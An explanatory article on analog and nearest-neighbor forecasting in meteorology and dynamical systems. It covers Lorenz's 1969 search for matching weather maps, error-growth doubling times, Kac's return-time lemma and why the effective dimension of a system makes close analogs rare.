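# Analog and Nearest-Neighbor Forecasting in Weather, Time Series and Unprecedented Situations

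## What is an analog forecast, and when should it work?

Analog forecasting predicts what a system will do next by finding an earlier time when it was in much the same state and assuming it will now do what it did then. The method needs a long record of the system but no equations for it. The system may be the atmosphere, the tide in a harbor or, more loosely, a company or a country. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave the method its modern form in 1969, when he searched past weather records for pairs of similar maps, and he introduced this sense of the word "analog." Statisticians call the same procedure nearest-neighbor prediction.

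Weather forecasters used analogs before the method had a name. Until the First World War, they relied mainly on experience and on their memory of similar patterns, according to *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012). The rival approach is to write down the physical laws that govern the system and calculate forward from the present. That approach prevailed in weather forecasting, and Lorenz himself favored it. Analogs remain useful where nobody knows the laws, or where solving them takes too much computation. Researchers have used them to forecast slow oscillations in tropical weather and how much sunlight reaches the ground.

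### The recipe

A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, noted that people often identify weather with "the complete state of the atmosphere at a particular instant". A list describing that complete state would be enormous, and real records hold only a small part of it.

The state from which the forecast starts is the target state, x. The library is the collection of past states that the forecaster searches, together with what followed each of them (many papers say catalog). It need not consist of observations. Platzer and Chapron (2025), in *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, also list archives of old forecasts, long computer simulations, and reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather from measurements and a model. The analog distance d(a, x) is a number for how much a past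 state a differs from x, and an analog is a past state for which that number is small. Its successor, s(a), is what followed it after the forecast interval T. The forecast then takes two steps:

1. Find the past state a in the library for which d(a, x) is smallest.
2. Predict that after the interval T the system will be in the state s(a).

Suppose that a forecaster wants tomorrow's noon temperature and has a library of five days, all invented, from the same season in earlier years.

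| Day | Pressure (hPa) | Temperature (°C) | Humidity (%) | Distance from today | Temperature next noon (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1004 | 12 | 80 | – | ? |
| A | 1018 | 14 | 60 | 2.47 | 15 |
| B | 1006 | 11 | 85 | 0.57 | 9 |
| C | 1001 | 17 | 80 | 1.04 | 16 |
| D | 995 | 8 | 90 | 1.57 | 7 |
| E | 1009 | 14 | 75 | 0.81 | 12 |

To get the distances, the forecaster divides each difference by a typical spread (10 hPa, 5 °C and 10 percentage points here), squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. Day B differs from today by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 of a spread, which gives a distance of 0.57. Day B is the nearest, so the forecast is 9 °C. A forecaster who distrusts a single case can average the temperatures that followed the k nearest days. With k = 2, days B and E give a forecast of 10.5 °C.

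Another variant copies the change that followed the analog. Day B cooled by two degrees, so today's 12 °C gives a forecast of 10 °C. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2020) showed in *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems* that copying the change is more accurate over short intervals, because the forecast starts from the true present state. Over long intervals, copying the change can produce large errors.

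The forecaster chooses how to measure distance, and this choice can change the forecast. Without the division by typical spreads, day C replaces day E as the second-nearest day, and the two-day average rises from 10.5 to 12.5 °C. Some day in the library is always the nearest, however little it resembles today, so Cecconi and colleagues count a past state as an analog only if its distance is at most some threshold ε. They also exclude states from the immediate past, because if the nearest match for today is yesterday, its successor is today, and the forecast is that nothing will change. With real weather records, forecasters usually keep to the same season as well, typically within two months of the target date.

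### Three assumptions

*Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell read at Cambridge in February 1873, distinguishes two principles. The first is that the same antecedents lead to the same consequents. Maxwell wrote that nobody can deny this, but that it is of little use in a world where "the same antecedents never again concur, and nothing ever happens twice". The exact date and place of an event might be among its antecedents, "in which case experience would go for nothing". The principle that people actually use is the weaker one that "from like antecedents follow like consequents", which is true only of some things. Maxwell thought it true of the larger motions of the Solar System, where a small error in the data makes a small error in the result. It fails for a rock that frost has loosened and left balanced on a mountainside. He added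 that such unstable cases multiply very quickly as the number of variables grows.

An analog forecast depends on the principle of like antecedents and on two other conditions that Maxwell's remark about date and place suggests.

The recorded state has to contain whatever matters for the future. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (Rupe, Vesselinov and Crutchfield, 2022) strictly defines a full state as one that completely determines later states by itself. Measurements rarely meet that standard, because many different full states produce the same readings. Two days with identical pressure, temperature and humidity may differ in whether a storm lies just beyond the horizon. Earlier readings help to tell such days apart, because they were also affected by conditions the instruments didn't measure. For example, the barometer may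 show the same value at noon on both days but have been falling on one and rising on the other.

Platzer and Chapron tested how an incomplete record affects analog forecasts, using a three-variable model of convection with random disturbances added to represent small, unrecorded motions. They started 50 runs from the same recorded state, each with its own disturbances, and the runs drifted apart, so even an exact match in the recorded variables would not have guaranteed a correct forecast. But as the library of past states grew, the states that followed the 50 nearest analogs came to have the same distribution as the runs. When the record is incomplete, a forecast should therefore give a range of outcomes, and analogs can provide that range if the library is large enough. About 1,000 independent past states, which the two researchers equate with some 20 years of atmospheric data, were enough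 to get the average right. Getting the spread right for a one-day forecast took about 6,000. Those figures are for a model with three recorded variables, and anything more complicated would need at least as many states.

Similar states must also evolve similarly for a while. This is the principle of like antecedents again, and mathematicians call the property continuity. If two states are close enough now, they will still be close after the interval T. How close they must be now depends on the system and on T.

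Finally, the system's governing rules must not have changed since the analog occurred. A system is stationary if these rules and its long-run statistics stay the same over time. Maxwell's worry about the date concerns stationarity, because if the date itself influences events, a perfect match from another year may be followed by a different outcome.

Platzer and colleagues worked out how the last two assumptions affect the error. For a good analog, the gap between its successor and the true future is approximately the sum of two terms. The first comes from the difference between the old rules and the present ones. The second is the initial mismatch, which the system's own motion stretches or shrinks. They illustrated this with a three-variable model that Lorenz published in 1963, running the analogs with one of the model's constants 10 percent too low. The mismatch term was much larger for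 the 100th-nearest analog than for the 10th-nearest, but the term for the changed rules was identical for both. A closer match therefore doesn't reduce the error from changed rules, and a longer library may make the forecast worse if the extra years come from a time when the system worked differently.

### Richardson's objection

The best-known attack on forecasting from past patterns came from Lewis Fry Richardson, the English scientist who proposed to calculate the weather from the equations of physics. The preface to his *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922) describes how the forecasting office in London worked. Stations telegraphed their readings, and clerks put them on a large map. The forecaster used an index compiled by Colonel E. Gold to find earlier maps that looked similar, then assumed that the atmosphere would do again what it had done before. Richardson granted that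 this method was attractive, because it required no troublesome calculation and the past atmosphere served as "a full-scale working model of its present self".

He objected by comparing weather forecasting with the *Nautical Almanac*, the tables of positions of the Sun, Moon, planets and stars that sailors used for navigation. The almanac's forecasts were extremely accurate, but they did not assume that the heavens repeat themselves. A given arrangement of stars, planets and satellites never occurs twice, so he saw no reason to expect a weather map to recur. Even approximate repetition evidently did not last, since three days was about the limit for forecasts in the British Isles.

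The point about exact recurrence is weaker than it seems, because an analog forecaster needs only similar past cases, not identical ones. The point about three days is stronger. If similar maps diverge that quickly, a library of past maps is of little use for forecasting next week. The almanac also shows that forecasts based on good laws can be more accurate than forecasts based on good records of the past.

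Tides, however, can be predicted well from past records. Cecconi and colleagues point out that Laplace had established the equations for tides long before anyone could apply them to a particular harbor, because the boundary conditions were too difficult. Tide tables were based on past records instead. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin showed that 10 or 20 regular oscillations, fitted to a harbor's own history, predicted its water level well. Fitting oscillations is not the same as searching for analogs, but it also uses past records to predict the future. The same reliance on past records let Richardson's contemporaries forecast the weather only about three days ahead.

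### Chaos, attractors and the life of a match

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chaos gives three properties of a chaotic system. It is deterministic, so its present state fixes its future. It is nonlinear, meaning that effects are not simply proportional to causes. It also depends sensitively on its starting point, so even a tiny difference between two states grows until their histories have nothing in common. Because the system is deterministic rather than random, two identical states would stay identical forever, but a forecaster never has two identical states.

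An attractor is the set of states that a system settles into and then moves among. A clock's pendulum ends up in the same regular swing however it is started, and the positions and speeds in that swing are its attractor. A chaotic system also has an attractor, but moves through it without ever repeating itself exactly. An analog search has a chance of working only because the forecaster doesn't have to find matches for the countless states outside the atmosphere's attractor, which are possible in principle but never arise.

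The effective dimension is the number of independent quantities needed to describe the states on the attractor at the precision that matters. It can be far smaller than the number of quantities measured. The clock's pendulum has a position and a speed, but its point in the cycle determines both, so one number is enough. For chaotic systems the dimension is usually not a whole number. Lorenz's 1963 model, for example, has three variables and a dimension of about 2.06. Precision matters because a forecaster can ignore small, fast motions that are irrelevant to the forecast. A complete description of seawater, including its tiny eddies, would need a huge number of quantities, but studies cited by Cecconi and colleagues found an effective dimension between 3 and 4 for the water level alone. For large-scale atmospheric circulation, Platzer and Chapron give a range of 10 to 20. The higher the dimension,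 the longer the record a forecaster needs to find a close match, and Cecconi and colleagues consider this a harder limit on the method than chaos.

Once a match is in hand, chaos decides how long it stays useful. The Lyapunov time is the time in which a small difference between two states of a chaotic system grows by a factor of about 2.7 (the number e). It is about 5 million years for the Solar System, which is why chaos never troubled the *Nautical Almanac*, and 36 days for the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion. Its inverse is the growth rate λ, known as the Lyapunov exponent. If the analog starts at a distance δ₀ from the target state, the difference after a time T is roughly

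δ(T) ≈ δ₀ e^(λT).

The forecaster decides what error is tolerable, Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the time for which the match is good enough:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

In a system with a Lyapunov time of two days, an analog that differs from the target state by 0.5 °C is useful for about 4.2 days if the tolerance is 4 °C. That is the Lyapunov time multiplied by 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8, which is the ratio of the tolerance to the initial difference. An analog twice as close adds only 1.4 days. Doubling the useful time to 8.3 days would require an analog eight times as close, at 0.06 °C. In a system without chaos, errors usually grow much more slowly, so the same match stays useful for longer.

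The formula strictly holds only when both δ₀ and Δ are very small, which real analog distances seldom are. Large differences tend to grow more slowly than small ones, so λ is a poor guide to how fast errors grow when the match is mediocre. Platzer and colleagues use a simpler rule, that analog forecasts of a chaotic system can work only for intervals shorter than the Lyapunov time. The formula allows longer intervals when the match is extremely close, but such matches are rare, so the simpler rule is safer for most real libraries.

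### What a forecast has to beat

A forecast can be accurate just because the weather is easy to predict, so meteorologists distinguish accuracy from skill. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research center, defines skill as accuracy relative to some reference forecast. Two standard references are persistence, which assumes that nothing will change, and climatology, which assumes that the long-run average will occur.

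Persistence and climatology are both closely related to analog forecasting. Choosing yesterday as the analog produces persistence, and averaging the successors of every state in the library produces a form of climatology. In the invented example, persistence predicts 12 °C and the average of all five successors is 11.8 °C. If tomorrow's noon temperature turns out to be 10 °C, the forecast from day B misses by 1 degree and both baselines miss by about 2. One such success could easily be luck, so only an average over many forecasts can show whether searching for similar states improves the forecast.

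Beating the baselines takes some skill. *WeatherBench* (2020), a standard test for machine-learning weather forecasts, gives their root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight. For the air temperature roughly 1.5 km above sea level, persistence has an error of 4.23 °C at three days and 4.56 °C at five. A climatology that ignores the season is worse, at 5.51 °C, but one with a separate average for each week of the year has an error of only 3.50 °C at any range. For temperature near the ground, persistence is slightly better than weekly climatology at three days (3.00 against 3.19 °C) and slightly worse at five (3.27 against 3.19 °C).

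A fair test compares a forecast with climatology or persistence, whichever is more accurate for the case at hand. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* restates an old result that a weighted mix of the two is more accurate than either alone. Few people who verify forecasts had used this mix, so a method with a published claim to skill may have beaten only the weaker baselines.

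## What did Lorenz find when he searched for matching weather maps?

Lorenz searched for matching maps to measure how predictable the atmosphere is, not to promote a forecasting method. The useful range of any forecast depends on how quickly small errors grow, and in the 1960s meteorologists estimated this with computer models. They ran a model twice from slightly different states and measured how long the difference between the runs took to double. Lorenz recalled in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982) that his own 28-variable model had given a doubling time of about four days. In 1966 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney settled on five days, after experiments with three larger models.

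Such experiments may reveal more about the model than about the weather, an objection that Dockery (1972) credited to G. D. Robinson in *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan*, a master's thesis that Lorenz supervised. The models calculated only large-scale motions explicitly, so it was uncertain how well they captured the effect of small-scale errors on larger weather systems.

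Analogs offered a way to run the same experiment on the real atmosphere. If two past maps are nearly alike, one can stand for the truth and the other for the truth plus a small error. The record contains what followed each map, so the difference between their successors shows how the error grows. Because both maps are real, the small-scale motions have had their full effect on them. Using real maps also avoids a problem with artificial errors that Anderson and Hubeny (1997) described in *A reexamination of methods for evaluating the predictability of the atmosphere*. An error added to a model state may produce a state off the attractor, which would never arise naturally, and the estimated doubling time may then be too long or too short.

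### Five years of maps

Lorenz published the search in 1969 as *Atmospheric Predictability as Revealed by Naturally Occurring Analogues*. His data covered 1963 to 1967, with two maps a day. Each map gave the heights at which the air pressure was 200, 500 and 850 millibars at 1,003 points over the Northern Hemisphere, so a state was a list of 3,009 numbers. The 500-millibar surface lies at about 5.5 km, higher where the air below is warmer, and large-scale winds blow roughly along its contours. Ideally, two analogs would also have similar water vapor, clouds, snow cover and sea-surface temperatures. Lorenz used heights because they were convenient, but wind or temperature would have worked equally well.

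For two states i and j, the difference at one pressure level p is the root-mean-square height difference over the S grid points:

D_p(i, j) = √[ (1/S) Σ_k (Z_ipk − Z_jpk)² ],

where Z_ipk is the height at point k in state i. Averaging over the three levels gives a single analog distance in meters. Lorenz also weighted the differences by season, because heights vary more at some times of year than at others. He compared only maps from different years and within a month of the same date, which prevented him from matching a map with its own immediate past. This left more than 400,000 pairs.

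Lorenz found many mediocre analogs and no good ones. Even the closest pair differed by more than half as much as an average pair. The two maps in almost every pair differed by about the same amount. Lorenz used a logarithmic scale on which 16 units correspond to a doubling of the distance, and Dockery gives the standard deviation of his sample as 2.11 units. One standard deviation therefore changed the distance by only about 10 percent, and a pair half as far apart as the average would lie more than seven standard deviations below the average.

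Lorenz estimated from this distribution that finding a pair with half the average difference would take 140 years of data. A record of that length contains 9,730 pairs of years, compared with 10 in a five-year record, so he expected to need nearly a thousand times as many comparisons to find a match that would still be poor. Gravelle, a meteorologist at Saint Louis University, cites Huug van den Dool's later estimate that finding a match across the hemisphere as close as the instruments could measure would take about 10³⁰ years.

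The differences between the closest pairs of maps grew by nearly 10 percent a day, a rate that would double them in about eight days. None could have doubled, because each was already more than half the average difference between unrelated maps, the level at which growth stops. Growth slows as differences approach this ceiling, so Lorenz treated eight days as an upper bound on the doubling time of small errors.

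### The quadratic hypothesis

The errors that matter to a forecaster are much smaller than any in Lorenz's sample. To estimate how fast they grow, he had to assume a shape for the whole growth curve. Let E be the error as a fraction of the ceiling. The quadratic hypothesis is

dE/dt = aE − bE².

The first term makes a small error grow in proportion to its size. The second is negligible at first but eventually cancels the first. Growth has to stop when E = 1, so a and b must be equal:

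dE/dt = aE(1 − E).

The solution is

E/(1 − E) = e^(a(t − t₀)),

where t₀ is the time at which the error reaches half the ceiling. The left-hand side doubles every (ln 2)/a days. When E is tiny, the left-hand side is almost equal to E, so this is also the doubling time of small errors.

Lorenz had a physical reason for the squared term. The most important nonlinear process in the equations of the atmosphere is advection, the transport of heat and momentum by the wind. The equations represent advection as a product of two quantities, so the equations for the error also contain such products.

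To find *a*, Lorenz plotted the size of errors on one day against their size a day earlier. The points lay close to a straight line along which the gap between the error and the ceiling shrank by 22 percent a day. Under the hypothesis, that gap is multiplied by e^(−*a*) each day when the error is large, so *a* is about 0.25 and the doubling time is 2.8 days. His own best estimate of the doubling time was 2.5 days.

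The eight-day and 2.5-day figures apply to errors of different sizes on the same growth curve. If small errors double in 2.5 days, they grow by 32 percent a day, but an error at 65 percent of the ceiling grows by only 9 percent a day, which corresponds to a doubling time of eight days. An error that starts at 11 percent of the ceiling reaches 20, 33, 50, 67, 80 and 89 percent at 2.5-day intervals.

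### How far to trust the extrapolation

The hypothesis makes the curve symmetrical, so the speed at which large errors approach the ceiling determines how fast small ones grow. Lorenz's data could not test this because they contained no errors in the lower half of the curve. In his 1975 paper on climate, Lorenz warned against the reverse inference, from the growth of small errors to the behavior of large ones. He wrote that the processes that make the atmosphere unstable need not be the ones that hold errors below their final size for long periods. If different processes control the two ends of the curve, the behavior of errors at one end cannot be reliably inferred from their behavior at the other.

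In the 1969 paper, Lorenz also considered the objection that the smallest errors might have happened to fall on states where errors grow unusually fast, which would have made the measured growth rate misleading. He rejected this explanation. Thirteen years later, he still described the results of the quadratic assumption as "reasonable, although not readily verifiable".

By then he had a better test, because the European Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was issuing forecasts for one to ten days ahead. Each date therefore had several forecasts made on different days, and any two of them amount to two runs of one model from slightly different states. Lorenz compared these forecasts of 500-millibar heights over 100 days in the winter of 1980–81. The smallest average difference was 25 meters, about 23 percent of a ceiling near 110 meters, and it took around 3.5 days to double.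 He plotted the daily growth of the differences against their size, and the points lay close to the parabola that the hypothesis predicts. The best fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors.

This supports the hypothesis for errors less than half the size of the smallest ones in the 1969 study. The evidence comes from a model, however, and model estimates of the doubling time had shortened as the models became more realistic, from five days in 1966 to three in 1969 and 2.4 in 1982. Lorenz acknowledged that this trend might continue. The curve also cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors, because errors in features such as thunderstorms double in hours or minutes. He therefore applied the doubling time only after the first day of a forecast.

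The ECMWF figures also show how poor the 1969 matches were as starting points for forecasts. The 25 meters was the average difference between a one-day forecast and the analysis, the best estimate of the heights that occurred. Lorenz's closest analog started with an error more than half as large as the ceiling.

### The atmosphere in a pan

Dockery repeated the study on a laboratory fluid, where the experimenter can control the conditions and, in principle, collect as long a record as needed. The apparatus, at the University of Maryland, was a rotating pan of water one meter in radius and 10 cm deep, heated at the rim and cooled at the center. Under the right conditions, such a pan develops a meandering jet around its center, much like the jet stream around the pole. Each revolution took two minutes and counted as one "day". A camera turning with the pan photographed tracers floating on the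 surface, and their streaks in the photographs showed the speed and direction of the flow.

Dockery did not get the long record. Dust on the water ended the first run. In the second, a glass cover kept the dust out but also reduced evaporation, which changed the flow, and by the time the flow looked right the film was jamming. Dockery had only about 100 usable photographs, all from the first run, and the velocities measured from them had errors of around 20 percent. He compared only photographs taken more than 20 revolutions apart.

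The closest pair differed by slightly less than half the average difference. Distances varied much more than in the atmosphere, with a standard deviation of 5.46 units against Lorenz's 2.11. Measurement error explains part of this, but Dockery also thought good matches were easier to find because he was comparing a single surface rather than three levels. He tried to get more matches by rotating one photograph relative to another, since a symmetrical pan has no fixed geography. This turned some average matches into fair ones but produced no more good ones, perhaps because the pan was unevenly heated or because the measurements were too rough to find the correct angle.

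The smallest errors Dockery could follow reliably were 65 percent of the ceiling. They grew by 11 percent a revolution, which gives a doubling time of 6.6 "days". Using the quadratic hypothesis, he estimated a doubling time of 1.7 "days" for truly small errors, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.2 to 2.8. Lorenz's 2.5 days lies inside this interval, and Dockery concluded that the two values were not statistically different. This agreement only weakly supports the 2.5-day figure, because the interval is wide and both estimates depend on the same untested extrapolation.

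### Longer records and simpler maps

Later searches had more data. *System Predictability Assessed by Low Wavenumber Fourier Components and Analogue Pair Progression* (Liddle, Moosmüller and Lewis, 2023) applied Lorenz's distance measure to the winters from 1979–80 to 2016–17. It compared every winter day with every day of the other 37 winters, making 5,694,300 comparisons. The closest pair differed by 72.7 meters, or 47 percent of the 155.2 meters typical of unrelated states. Lorenz had expected to need 140 years of data to find a pair that differed by half the average. But the two studies are not strictly comparable, because Liddle and colleagues used only winter days and allowed matches between early December and late February.

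The maps for December 9, 1986 and January 23, 2014 both showed a strong ridge of high pressure over the eastern Pacific, and they looked strikingly alike across the region. But within three days before or after those dates, the researchers could see only vague similarities.

A forecaster can also look for closer matches by comparing less of the information in each map. Gutzler and Shukla (1984) searched 15 winters of Northern Hemisphere maps and tested the effects of filtering out small features, averaging over time and matching smaller regions. All three changes lower the effective dimension, which makes closer matches more likely. But they also leave out small features, day-to-day changes or the weather outside the region, any of which may affect what happens next. Gravelle lists the study among early attempts at analog forecasting that had limited success, though later work with smaller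 regions did better.

Liddle and colleagues also examined how long different features of matching maps stay alike. They took 22,287 pairs that differed by at most 100 meters, about 0.4 percent of the total, and separated the flow around the hemisphere into waves of different widths. The broadest waves stayed more alike than those in unrelated pairs for longer than the 10 to 14 days usually attributed to Lorenz, in some cases for all 21 days studied. The researchers admit that the 100-meter threshold was partly arbitrary, but a stricter one gave too few pairs for a smooth curve.

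### The two-week limit

Meteorologists often give two weeks as the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024), that number came from Charney's panel rather than from Lorenz's analogs. The panel extrapolated from the five-day doubling time in a model by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa, and put the limit at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

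An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks if nothing slows it. With Lorenz's doubling time of 2.5 days, the same growth takes one week. But the limit on forecasting also depends on the initial error and how much error is tolerable, and growth slows as errors become large, so halving the doubling time doesn't necessarily halve the limit. In 1982 Lorenz thought that a perfect model could eventually give skillful forecasts more than two weeks ahead, even with a doubling time of about 2.5 days.

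Lorenz explained in 1975 why better instruments cannot extend the range of forecasts indefinitely. They could if small errors always doubled in 2.5 days, because each halving of the initial error would add another 2.5 days to the forecast. But errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day they produce errors of roughly one degree in temperature and one meter per second in wind at larger scales, however good the large-scale measurements were. These errors then double about every three days. Two weeks of unchecked doubling would turn one degree into 25, so the growth must level off before then, and Lorenz put the absolute limit on forecasts at "a few weeks". Joseph Smagorinsky, who built one of the models that the panel used, concluded in 1969 that the limit was at least three weeks.

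## Why are close matches so rare in complex systems?

Lorenz found no good match in five years of weather maps, and a later search through 38 winters did little better. Both results follow from a rule about how long a system takes to return to a state like an earlier one. The rule applies to any system that keeps moving within a limited set of states, and it gives a rough estimate of how long a record must be before a forecaster can expect to find a match.

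### How long a state takes to return

In 1890 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that a system will return arbitrarily close to its starting state infinitely many times if it stays within a bounded set of states and loses nothing to friction. An idealized gas in a sealed box is one example. The theorem can fail for some starting states, but their total probability is zero. Cecconi and colleagues note that it also extends to systems with friction, provided the starting state lies on the attractor. If the atmosphere's rules never changed, today's weather would therefore recur as closely as anyone liked.

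The theorem does not give the waiting time, which can be enormous. Ernst Zermelo used recurrence to attack Ludwig Boltzmann's explanation of why processes such as the mixing of gases run in only one direction. He argued that if the molecules must eventually return to their starting arrangement, the gases must eventually unmix. Boltzmann agreed that the initial state would recur, but only after so long that there was "no possibility of ever observing it".

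The mathematician Mark Kac later found the average wait. Take some region of states, for example all those within a certain distance of today's, and let p be its probability, which is the share of time that the system spends there in the long run. Kac's lemma states that

mean return time = 1/p,

measured in time steps. The reasoning is short. Suppose that an observer watches the system for T steps and counts N visits to the region. The gaps between successive visits together fill the T steps, so the average gap is T/N. The share of time in the region is N/T, and over a long enough period this approaches p. The average gap therefore approaches 1/p. The argument assumes that the system is ergodic, meaning that its long-run share of time in each region does not depend on where it started.

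For example, a type of weather that occurs on 2 percent of days returns after 50 days on average. But if it usually lasts five days at a time, most of these returns come the next day, and new spells begin about 250 days apart. Five nearly identical days in a row help a forecaster little more than one, so the useful size of a library is the number of independent states in it.

### From waiting time to library size

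By Kac's lemma, the average wait for a close analog of a state depends on how much of its time the system spends near that state.

Suppose first that the states are spread evenly along a line of length L. A segment of length ε contains a fraction ε/L of them. If the states fill a square instead, a small square with sides of length ε contains (ε/L)², and in a cube the fraction is (ε/L)³. For an attractor of effective dimension D, the probability is roughly (ε/L)^D, even when D is not a whole number. The mean return time is one over this probability, and the library has to be at least about that long:

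M ≈ (L/ε)^D.

M is the number of independent states in the library, ε is the mismatch the forecaster will accept, and L is the width of the attractor. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

For a match within 10 percent of the attractor's width, M is 10^D. With one independent state a day, a system of dimension 3 needs 1,000 days, or less than three years. Dimension 6 needs a million days, about 2,700 years, and dimension 13 needs 27 billion years, roughly twice the age of the universe. A past state has to match on every independent quantity, and in this example nine out of ten states that match on all the earlier quantities fail on the next. Statisticians call this growth in the need for data the curse of dimensionality.

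Even a library of the required length may contain no match. If returns happen at random times, a library as long as the mean return time has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one match. Raising the chance to 95 percent requires a library three times as long.

### Twenty variables and twenty-one

Cecconi and colleagues tested the formula on a model that Lorenz introduced in 1996. Its N variables form a ring, like measurements of some weather quantity at points around a circle of latitude, and each changes according to

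dX_n/dt = X_{n−1}(X_{n+1} − X_{n−2}) − X_n + F.

The product transfers energy between neighboring variables, the next term damps the motion and the constant F drives it. The researchers set F to 5 and ran the model with 20 variables and then with 21, and both versions were chaotic. For each of 1,000 target states, they measured the fraction of a library that lay within a distance ε, using libraries of up to 10 million states. If the formula is right, halving a small ε should divide that fraction by 2^D, so the fractions also give the dimension D.

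The 20-variable version had a dimension of about 6.6, and the 21-variable version only about 3.1. The dimension normally rises with the number of variables, but Cecconi and colleagues chose an unusual case to show that it need not. They could find matches as close as one ten-thousandth of the attractor's size with 21 variables, but with 20, even 10 million states were too few for a match within 1 percent. By the formula, a match within 1 percent would take roughly 16 trillion states with 20 variables, compared with about 1.6 million with 21.

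This kind of counting is also a standard way to estimate the dimension of an attractor from data, but short records make the estimate unreliable. Cecconi and colleagues cite the physicist Leonard Smith's recommendation to use at least 42^D states for an attractor of dimension D, which is about 130 million for D = 5 and 5.5 billion for D = 6. In the 1980s many researchers applied the method to much shorter experimental records, and misleading results appeared even in important journals. A forecaster may therefore be unable to tell from a record whether it is long enough.

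### Regular systems have the same problem

Chaos makes similar states diverge, but analogs can fail even without it, because a perfectly regular system can still almost never repeat itself. Cecconi and colleagues give the example of a chain of oscillators whose frequencies have no common multiple.

The state of a system of 12 ideal pendulums with unrelated periods is the point each pendulum has reached in its cycle. Finding a past moment when one pendulum was within a given tenth of its cycle takes about 10 independent observations. For two pendulums it takes about 100, and for all 12 it takes about a trillion. Matches are this rare even though the system is not chaotic. Any match would remain equally good forever, because the mismatch in each pendulum would never grow.

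Cecconi and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to forecasting depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who knows a system's laws can calculate forward from its present state, but chaos limits how far ahead the calculation is useful. A forecaster who has only past data must first find a similar past state, and the difficulty of finding one depends mostly on the dimension.

Chaos still means that longer forecasts need more data. A match stays useful for one extra Lyapunov time only if it starts about 2.7 times closer, and by the library-size formula this requires e^D times as many states, where D is the system's dimension. That factor is about 8 for Lorenz's 1963 model, which has dimension 2.06, about 735 at dimension 6.6, and more than 440,000 at dimension 13. A forecaster can realistically extend the forecast range by collecting more data in a chaotic system with few dimensions,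 but not in one with 13.

### How long would a forecaster have to wait?

Lorenz's search was easier than a forecaster's because any two similar maps would have served his purpose, whereas a forecaster needs a match for today's map.

The closest pair of winter maps that Liddle and colleagues found in nearly 5.7 million comparisons differed by 47 percent of the typical difference. A forecaster with a single winter day to match gains only 90 comparisons from each additional winter, and would need about 63,000 winters to make as many. This estimate is crude because it rests on one closest pair, but it shows why a few more decades of records would not solve the problem.

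The same numbers give a rough dimension for the hemispheric circulation. If the chance that two maps differ by less than a fraction r of the typical difference is r^D, then one pair in 5.7 million at 0.47 implies a D of about 20. Neighboring days are not independent, so there were fewer independent comparisons than that, and D may be somewhat lower. Either way, D is near the top of the 10 to 20 range that Platzer and Chapron give for large-scale circulation.

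Huug van den Dool's estimate of 10³⁰ years, published in 1994, was for a much closer match, one within the error of the observations. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances*, restate the argument. Treat a weather map as N independent quantities, and let α be the probability that two arbitrary maps agree closely enough in one of them. Van den Dool obtained α by assuming that the differences between maps follow a bell curve. The steps are then:

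1. The probability that a given past map agrees with today's in all N quantities is α^N.
2. The probability that it fails to match is 1 − α^N.
3. The probability that all M maps in the library fail is (1 − α^N)^M.
4. For a 95 percent chance of at least one match, this last probability can be at most 0.05, so M has to be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α^N), or about 3/α^N.

The factor of 3 is the same one that raised the chance of a match from 63 to 95 percent above.

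Invented values show how a number like 10³⁰ arises. If α is 0.1, a forecaster needs 3,000 past maps to match three quantities and 3 × 10³⁰ to match 30. Loosening the tolerance enough to double α would reduce the number of maps needed for 30 quantities by a factor of about a billion. The exponent in 10³⁰ is therefore only a rough estimate, but plausible changes to it still leave a close match far out of reach.

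*Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on the US government's climate website, repeats van den Dool's estimate. ENSO is the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, an irregular alternation of warm and cool conditions in the tropical Pacific. The article describes a forecast based on six past cases, which spread widely, and explains that a more sophisticated way of choosing them would have left nearly as much spread because the pool contained no cases that were close enough.

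These waiting times are all averages, and individual waits can differ widely from them. Catherine Nicolis showed in 1998 that the standard deviation of the return time can be very large relative to its mean, as Platzer and colleagues summarize her results. Even when returns happen at random, the standard deviation equals the mean, and about one wait in ten is less than a tenth of the average, while one in twenty is more than three times the average. A forecaster may therefore find a good match in a short library by luck, but that is little evidence that the next forecast will have one too.

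Nicolis also found that return times differ greatly between parts of the attractor. This follows from Kac's lemma, because the system takes longer to return to regions it visits less often. Unusual states take the longest to recur, although they are often the ones people most want a forecast for.

### How far away is the nearest match?

A forecaster cannot wait for the library to grow, so Platzer and colleagues asked how far the closest states in a library of M independent states will be from the target state.

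Their derivation starts with the number of library states within a distance r of the target state. On average this is M r^D, with r in suitable units. The distance to the k-th nearest analog is roughly the one at which this average reaches k. Setting M r^D equal to k gives

r_k ≈ (k/M)^(1/D).

With k = 1, this is the earlier library-size formula solved for distance. The table applies it to a library of 10,000 states and gives distances as fractions of a length comparable to the size of the attractor.

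| Effective dimension | Nearest analog | 25th-nearest analog | Growth in library needed to halve either distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 8 times |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 64 times |
| 13 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 8,192 times |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 65,536 times |

If the 10,000 states are independent days, they cover about 27 years. At dimension 13, halving the distance to the nearest analog would take about 224,000 years of data.

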